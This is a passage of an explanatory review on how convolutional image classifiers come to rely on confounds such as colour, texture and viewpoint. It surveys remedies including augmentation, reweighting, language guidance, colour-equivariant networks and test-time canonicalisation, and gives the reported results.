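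A larger set of viewpoints is also likely to include one close to the missing view, which could explain the gain. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the training views nearest to the missing ones and then added views further and further away. Scores on the unseen combinations still rose.

They also compared a shared network, which used the same convolutional layers for both tasks and split only at the end, with separate networks that had no layers in common. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. Separate networks also beat a shared network with eight times as many units, so size doesn't explain the difference.

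Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the final convolutional layer. For each unit, which computes one of the network's internal numbers, they averaged the responses to each combination and scaled them from 0 to 1. A unit that recognises a category should respond strongly to that category and respond equally from every viewpoint. They measured the first property as

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

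where *a* is the average response to the unit's preferred category and *b* the average response to the others. The second is

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred category across viewpoints).

The specialisation score is the geometric mean of selectivity and invariance. Suppose a unit's response to one car model averages 0.8 and ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, while its response to the other models averages 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its specialisation is √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. Viewpoint units are scored the same way, with category and viewpoint swapped.

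Specialisation and scores on unseen combinations both rose with the number of combinations, and both were higher in separate networks. One plausible reason separate networks did better is that a shared layer has to keep viewpoint information that one task needs and the other should ignore. The link between specialisation and scores is a correlation, since nobody changed the units' specialisation directly and measured the effect.

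### Variation in only some objects or classes

In those experiments, every category appeared from the same number of viewpoints. In collected photographs, some classes vary much more than others. Eulig and colleagues give the example of yellow school buses among cars of every other colour. They tested a simplified version in which one class always had the same value of the confound, while the other two classes appeared with both remaining values.

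For most factors, variation in those two classes hardly changed accuracy on the third class across nine models, compared with full confounding. Lightness showed the clearest gain, at 15 to 32 percentage points, but this gain varied widely with the choice of classes. Accuracy for position had little room to improve because most networks already predicted it almost perfectly.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the same problem with their rendered objects, in three steps. They first varied every training object in a share of its pictures, from 5% to 95%. Accuracy on new objects improved for every factor, but changes in pose and size still greatly reduced accuracy when half of each object's pictures varied.

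Next they varied only some of the objects in training and showed the rest in their standard setting. When few objects varied, the losses were larger than with no variation at all. With no variation, a new position caused a loss of about 5 percentage points and coloured light a loss of about 2. When 5% of the objects varied, each caused a loss of nearly 40. The losses returned to their original level only once enough objects varied, and for some factors about half of the objects had to vary before the loss came close to its minimum.

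With 50 objects per class, 5% is only two or three objects on average. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, meaning the network learns its particular training examples too closely. For instance, it may associate coloured light with the few objects that appeared in it. This could also explain why 5% was harmful here but very helpful in DiagViB-6, where the exceptions used many different handwritten digits.

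Varying one factor in half the objects also reduced the losses from the other factors, by 1 to 3 points on average. The loss from pose shrank little when any other single factor varied, but it shrank more than the loss from any other factor when all five varied together.

In the third step, objects varied in only 27 of the 54 classes, and only half the objects in those classes varied. The average gap after fine-tuning was 50 percentage points, compared with 20 when nothing varied in training. The gap for coloured light was 50 points, compared with 3 before, and the gap for pose was 60, compared with 50 before. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain. In their text, Ibrahim and colleagues treat the figures as comparable with the earlier gaps, but a caption describes them as differences between the two groups of classes.

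The variation had probably become a confound itself. If coloured light appears only with 27 classes, a network can rule out the other 27 whenever it detects coloured light, and this rule is never wrong in training. The rule then fails on every object from those other classes that is shown in coloured light. Variation in one class helped other classes only if they were very similar to it. Ibrahim and colleagues judged similarity by the meaning of the class names, which is only a rough guide to how alike the objects look.

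In these experiments, as in those on missing combinations, a network learns which combinations of cues occur in its training data. It doesn't learn a general rule such as "ignore colour" from a few examples. Variation helps most when it covers every class and many different objects.

The imaginary set of 10,000 vehicle photographs has the same weakness. Its 450 yellow cars, lorries and coaches contradict the rule that every yellow vehicle is a school bus, but all 1,000 school buses are yellow, so no picture contradicts the rule that every school bus is yellow. A network that requires both yellow paint and the shape of a school bus can classify the whole set correctly and still miss every white school bus. Adding more cars in more colours wouldn't change that. Photographs of white school buses would contradict the second rule, and fifty different buses would probably help much more than fifty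 photographs of the same one. They would be less certain to help with green school buses, which would still be missing from the set.

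## Reducing unwanted dependence

Because photographs of unusual cases such as white school buses may be hard to find, researchers have looked for ways to make networks depend less on colour, texture or viewpoint without collecting new pictures. Some methods alter the training pictures or change how much each one counts. Others build the desired behaviour into the network, or alter each test picture before the network classifies it. Most of these methods require someone to know in advance what shouldn't matter, and many lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

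### Altering the training pictures

Augmentation can randomly shift the hue of every training vehicle so that yellow paint no longer predicts "school bus". This method only works for changes that the developer chooses beforehand and that software can imitate.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different augmentations and tested them on the cue-conflict images. They found that the standard training recipe favours texture. The recipe crops a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. A crop of a cat may show only fur, so texture still predicts the label when the overall shape is missing. Training on centre crops instead raised shape bias from 0.20 to 0.28 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

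They then added other changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes.

| Training | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 0.26 | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
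| Gaussian blur | 0.31 | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.36 | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 0.49 | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 0.55 | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 0.62 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of images that the network classified by shape more than tripled, so shape bias didn't rise only because the network relied less on texture. Colour distortion gave the best trade-off, adding almost 6 points on sketches without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The last three changes raised shape bias from 0.36 to 0.62 but lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly 5 points and added less than 1 point on sketches.

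Hermann and colleagues also tested SimCLR, which learns without labels. Its shape bias was 0.37, compared with 0.40 for a network trained with labels and the same augmentations. The augmentations therefore seem to matter more than whether the network uses labels.

An augmentation aimed at one factor can affect others. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of one augmentation and the random seed, then compared their errors using the factor labels of ImageNet-X. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, made the networks more robust to unusual colours and dark lighting but more sensitive to pose. Blur made them more robust to texture but also more sensitive to pose. Random crops made them more robust to pose and partly visible objects but less robust to unusual subtypes of a class.

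These effects are changes in the error ratio, which is the error rate for one factor divided by the overall error rate. The ratio can rise even when the network makes fewer mistakes. Suppose colour jitter lowers the overall error rate from 24% to 22% and the error rate on unusual poses from 20% to 19%. The ratio for pose then rises from 0.83 to 0.86. The finding that colour jitter "hurts" pose therefore means that pose accounts for relatively more of the remaining errors, but not necessarily that there are more errors in total.

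Colour jitter and blur cannot show a network an object from a new viewpoint, such as the back of a bus. Methods such as ViewFool (2022) and VIAT (2023) use adversarial viewpoints, which are chosen because they make a network fail. Training on these views can target the network's weaknesses in 3D. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) object that augmentation requires developers to fix the range of changes in advance and retrain an existing model for each new kind of change. They cite evidence that augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes and gives less robustness on classes with few training images.

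### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2018 paper that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Their networks trained on stylised images did have a stronger shape bias and better results on pictures corrupted by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. But stylising a picture also changes its colours and contrast in many ways, so the robustness could have come from this variety rather than from the shape bias.

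In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. One network learned first from stylised images and another from edge maps, which are black-and-white pictures showing only the outlines an edge detector found. Both then continued training with ordinary photographs added.

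On 400 conflict images, a network trained only on photographs followed the shape 63 times, the stylised-image network 144 times and the edge-map network 155 times. Training on stylised images made the network considerably more robust to corruptions, while edge maps gave no consistent benefit. If shape bias caused robustness, the edge-map network should have been at least as robust as the stylised-image one.

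Mummadi and colleagues then tried different mixtures of training images. Edge maps painted in the style of artworks, with no photographic texture, gave the strongest shape bias. Blending these equally with the original photographs gave the best robustness but greatly reduced shape bias. They conclude that robustness comes from varied styles on pictures that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is a by-product. Their networks and datasets were small, but because they changed the training data directly, their results are stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of networks that are already trained.

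They also raised the shape bias of an ordinary network considerably by retraining only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal responses. This suggests that the network had already learned shape features but gave them little weight. Hermann and colleagues found similar evidence in AlexNet. Using the output of its last convolutional layer, a simple classifier identified the shape in conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's own answers mostly followed texture.

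In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a link between shape bias and robustness in 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They used the same software and image preparation for every test because published scores often come from slightly different set-ups. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with no significant outliers. On other tests, networks with adversarial training often showed a different trend from the rest, so conclusions drawn from one group may not hold for the other.

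Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no bias they tested, including shape bias and a preference for fine or coarse detail, can explain on its own how well a network performs under new conditions. By contrast, Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across 16 networks with different architectures (a correlation of 0.66). Kim and colleagues reported the same reversal.

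Shape bias is therefore a poor target for someone who wants a robust model. A developer worried about fog or camera noise would learn more by testing the model on foggy or noisy pictures.

### Reweighting the training pictures

Reweighting leaves the pictures unchanged but makes some count more than others during training. The aim is to make the nuisance and the label independent, so that knowing a picture's colour, for example, no longer helps to predict its label. Puli and colleagues give each picture the weight

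weight = p(label) / p(label | nuisance),

where the numerator is how common the label is overall and the denominator is how common it is among pictures with the same nuisance value.

In their coloured-digit data, where colour matches the label 90% of the time and shape 75%, the two labels are about equally common. A picture whose colour matches its label gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. A picture whose colour points to the wrong label gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. For 1,000 pictures, this gives:

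| Which cue matches the label | Pictures | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 675 | 0.56 | 375 |
| Colour only | 225 | 0.56 | 125 |
| Shape only | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Neither | 25 | 5 | 125 |

Colour now matches the label in 500 of the 1,000 weighted pictures, no better than guessing, while shape still matches in 750. A network that minimises its weighted errors should therefore use shape.

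Reweighting isn't always enough, because a feature can mix the label with the nuisance. Suppose one measurement equals the label minus the nuisance and another equals the label plus the nuisance. Each still helps to predict the label after reweighting, but its relation to the label changes whenever the link between label and nuisance changes. The nuisance cancels out in their sum, so the sum is safe to use. Puli and colleagues add a penalty that favours such combinations. A second network estimates how strongly the nuisance depends on the first network's representation and the label taken together, and the penalty grows with that estimate.

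The next table shows accuracy on new pictures that follow the training correlation ("familiar") and on pictures where the correlation is reversed.

| Task | Ordinary training: familiar | Ordinary training: reversed | Reweighting: familiar | Reweighting: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

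On the digits, the reweighted network reached 75% accuracy in both conditions, the highest possible without colour. Reweighting lowered accuracy on familiar pictures by 15 points, which was unavoidable because colour was the better predictor there. A developer who is certain that the correlation will never change would be better off without reweighting.

The method needs a measurement of the nuisance for every training picture, but not for test pictures. The measurement can be crude. For the digits, Puli and colleagues used the most intense pixel, which reveals the colour. For the birds, they used the outer border of the picture, which shows mostly background. For the X-rays, they used the border outside the lungs.

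Computing the weights requires knowing what the nuisance is, and measuring it incompletely may leave part of the problem in place. X-ray scanners leave traces across the whole image, and departments in one hospital may use different scanners without recording which. The border of an X-ray contains only some of these traces, which may be why accuracy on the reversed X-rays reached only 61%.

Missing combinations of label and nuisance value are a harder limit, because reweighting only changes how much existing images count. If the training set has no white school buses, for example, reweighting can't teach a network what one looks like. The theory behind the method assumes that every nuisance value can occur with every label.

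Very rare combinations also make reweighting difficult. If colour matched the label in 99% of the 4,851 training digits, only about 49 pictures would have a colour that didn't match. Each would have a weight of 50, so together they would carry half of the total weight, and the network might memorise them. Puli and colleagues also tried generating new pictures in which label and nuisance are independent, but this did worse, with 68% on the reversed digits and 41% on the reversed X-rays.

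### Language guidance when the confound is unknown

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tested whether a pretrained language model can supply an image classifier, during training, with some of the information missing from its labels. The label "waterbird", for example, doesn't include the facts that a waterbird has feathers and a beak, or that it resembles a landbird more than a lake. The method doesn't require anyone to name the confound.

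The study tried two methods. Explicit guidance turns a written description of each class into a vector. For every batch of *N* training pictures, it compares two tables, one of the similarities between the pictures' vectors (*S*ᵥ) and one of the similarities between their classes' descriptions (*S*ₗ). The quantity that training reduces is

classification loss + λ · ‖*S*ᵥ − *S*ₗ‖² / *N*²,

where λ sets how much the descriptions count. If two descriptions are similar, the network learns to give pictures of those classes similar vectors. Implicit guidance instead places a frozen part of the language model between the image encoder and the final classifier, and uses only the ordinary labels.

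| Dataset and confound | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces: hair colour with gender | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds: background with kind of bird | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10: a different tint for each class | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Guidance clearly helped with the faces. Accuracy on non-blonde women, who were rare or absent in training, rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with explicit guidance and to 53.8% with implicit guidance. Guidance hardly helped with the tinted pictures, where random guessing would score 10%. Each class had its own tint in training, so a model could classify every training picture correctly by tint alone.

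Both methods add little training time. A ResNet-18 took 576 seconds to train on the faces without guidance, 591 with explicit guidance and 587 with implicit guidance. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.1%, while implicit guidance lowered it to 93.4%.

The study's controls suggest that the meaning of the descriptions explains only part of the gains from explicit guidance, although the study attributes the gains to meaning. On the faces, accuracy still reached 68.9% when descriptions were assigned to the wrong classes, which preserved about 70% of the full gain. For implicit guidance, a language model with shuffled weights reached 70.9%, preserving about two thirds of the gain. A block with random weights scored only 57.4%, less than ordinary training, so not every added component helps. On CIFAR-10, where no confound was present, wrongly assigned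 descriptions lowered accuracy to 93.1%, so correct descriptions matter there.

### Sharing filters across colours

A third approach builds the desired behaviour into the network. An ordinary CNN trained mostly on red cars may have to relearn its car features for blue ones. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that automatically applies what it learns in one colour to others.

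If red, green and blue are the three axes of a space, greys lie along its diagonal, and changing the hue means rotating the space around that diagonal. In the first layer, the network therefore makes three copies of every filter, with their colour weights rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°.

A filter one pixel wide with weights (1, 0, −1) subtracts blue from red. Rotating the hue of a yellow school-bus pixel with RGB values (240, 180, 20) by 120° gives (20, 240, 180).

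| Copy of the filter | Weights | Response to the yellow pixel | Response after the hue rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, −1) | 220 | −160 |
| 120° | (−1, 1, 0) | −60 | 220 |
| 240° | (0, −1, 1) | −160 | −60 |

The rotation moves each of the three numbers down one row, with the last moving to the top. This is equivariance, and the hue can still be read from the responses. Later layers apply their filters to all three rows, again using copies with the rows shifted in the same cyclic order, so their responses shift in the same way. If the network finally keeps only the largest response in each group, it gets 220 for both pixels. This makes the output invariant to these hue rotations and discards the overall hue.

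Lengyel and colleagues tested how discarding colour information affects a task that requires it. Networks had to identify both a digit and its colour (red, green or blue) after training on a set in which some of the 30 combinations were rare. The equivariant network got 91.4% right and an ordinary CNN 71.6%. Adding the final invariance step, which discards colour, reduced the equivariant network's score to 29.4%, close to the 33% or so expected from identifying every digit correctly but choosing the colour at random.

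Invariance is sometimes the better choice. In a second test, networks had to identify only the digit, and each digit had a typical hue with some random spread. The equivariant network did better while hue was a useful clue, but the invariant version did better once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48°, because hue was then mostly noise.

For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues included the invariance step and compared networks with about the same number of weights. In the table, "Shifted" is accuracy averaged over hue shifts all round the colour wheel.

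| Network (ResNet-18) | Flowers: normal | Flowers: shifted | ImageNet: normal | ImageNet: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Equivariant in the first two of four stages | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant in two stages, with colour jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| Equivariant throughout, with colour jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

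The new equivariant architecture helped considerably, but colour jitter alone helped more under hue shifts on all eight datasets in the main comparison. The equivariant network's accuracy peaked at shifts of 0°, 120° and 240° and fell in between, where no copy of the filter matches the shift exactly. Jitter covers these intermediate shifts, so the two methods work well together. The choice of augmentation matters, though, since AugMix raised accuracy on unshifted flower images to 75.5% but left it at 16.0% under hue shifts.

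The extra filters also make the network slower. A fully equivariant ResNet-18 needs 10.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 7.4 billion if only the first two stages are equivariant and 3.6 billion for an ordinary ResNet-18. Lengyel and colleagues also gave the fully equivariant network fewer channels to keep the number of weights the same. This probably explains its lower accuracy on ImageNet (66.9% without jitter).

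Lengyel and colleagues adapted their design from the networks that Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016 for quarter turns and mirror images. Those networks keep a copy of each filter for every quarter turn, so a filter that detects vertical edges has a rotated copy that detects horizontal ones. Full invariance to half turns would make 6 and 9 indistinguishable, and the approach doesn't extend to changes in 3D viewpoint, which reveal surfaces that were hidden before.

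### Restoring a typical view at test time

The last approach changes the picture and leaves the classifier alone. FoCAL, the method of Singhal and colleagues, generates several versions of a picture and passes the most typical one to the classifier, much as people sometimes turn a sideways object in their mind before naming it. The method needs no training, but the user has to specify which kind of change to undo.

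Two pretrained models score the candidates, and the lowest combined score, or "energy", wins. CLIP compares the candidate *x* with the name of every class. If *s*(*x*, *c*) is its similarity to class *c*, then

*E*(CLIP) = α · mean of *s*(*x*, *c*) − β · maximum of *s*(*x*, *c*),

where α and β are constants. The energy is low when a picture closely matches one class and matches the others poorly. The second score comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. FoCAL adds noise to the candidate and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise. The error should be smaller for pictures that resemble its training data.

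A sideways photograph and its upright copy produce the same set of rotated versions, apart from corners lost in rotation, so FoCAL should pick the same version for both. This makes the classifier's answer consistent but not necessarily correct, since it would be just as consistent if FoCAL always chose the upside-down version.

For rotation, Singhal and colleagues tried eight angles, 45° apart, and used only the CLIP score on ImageNet.

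| Classifier | Upright, unaided | Upright, with FoCAL | Randomly rotated, unaided | Randomly rotated, with FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |

FoCAL lowers accuracy on upright pictures because it sometimes turns them the wrong way. With CLIP, it gains 6.9 points on randomly rotated pictures and loses 1.9 on upright ones, so it raises overall accuracy when more than about 22% of pictures are randomly rotated. For the ResNet-50, the threshold is about 40%. In a preliminary test, a simple comparison of energies distinguished upright pictures from rotated ones with 95% accuracy, so a system could perhaps skip FoCAL for most upright pictures.

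FoCAL searched for a tint that undoes the effect of coloured light. This raised CLIP's accuracy on tinted pictures by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 for strong tints. Purpose-built colour correction estimates the colour of the light much more accurately, with a median error of 1.3° on a standard test, compared with 6.4° for FoCAL, which looks for a typical picture rather than a neutral one.

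Viewpoint is harder, because the candidates have to show sides of the object that the camera didn't see. FoCAL uses TRELLIS, a program that generates a 3D model from one picture, and renders that model from up to 60 directions. On computer-rendered objects, accuracy rose from 12% to 62% from the worst viewpoints but fell somewhat from good ones. Singhal and colleagues had first removed objects with ambiguous labels or few recognisable views, which left 14,789 of about 46,000.

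FoCAL was also tested on video frames of real objects, selected because the classifier gave the right class a probability below 30%. It raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating them by a random angle in the picture plane raised accuracy to 38.8%, which is about three quarters of the same gain. When researchers select pictures because a model fails on them, almost any change is likely to help. FoCAL's own contribution on these frames is therefore closer to 11 percentage points than to 44.

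The method is slow. On a single graphics card it took about 0.5 seconds per picture for rotation, 5 seconds for colour and 13 seconds for viewpoint. These speeds might be acceptable for sorting an archive but not for use in a moving car.

FoCAL could also "correct" an object that really is unusual. If a photograph shows a purple lemon, the most typical version may well be a yellow one. Using that version could help a classifier that only labels the object, but it would mislead anyone who asked about the colour. Rotating a photograph of a car lying on its roof would put the car upright but the road above it. If this version scored as more typical, an accident-detection system would miss the crash. Singhal and colleagues didn't test such cases. In another experiment, their scoring rated the daytime version of a street above the night-time one 91% of the time, even though both scenes were possible.
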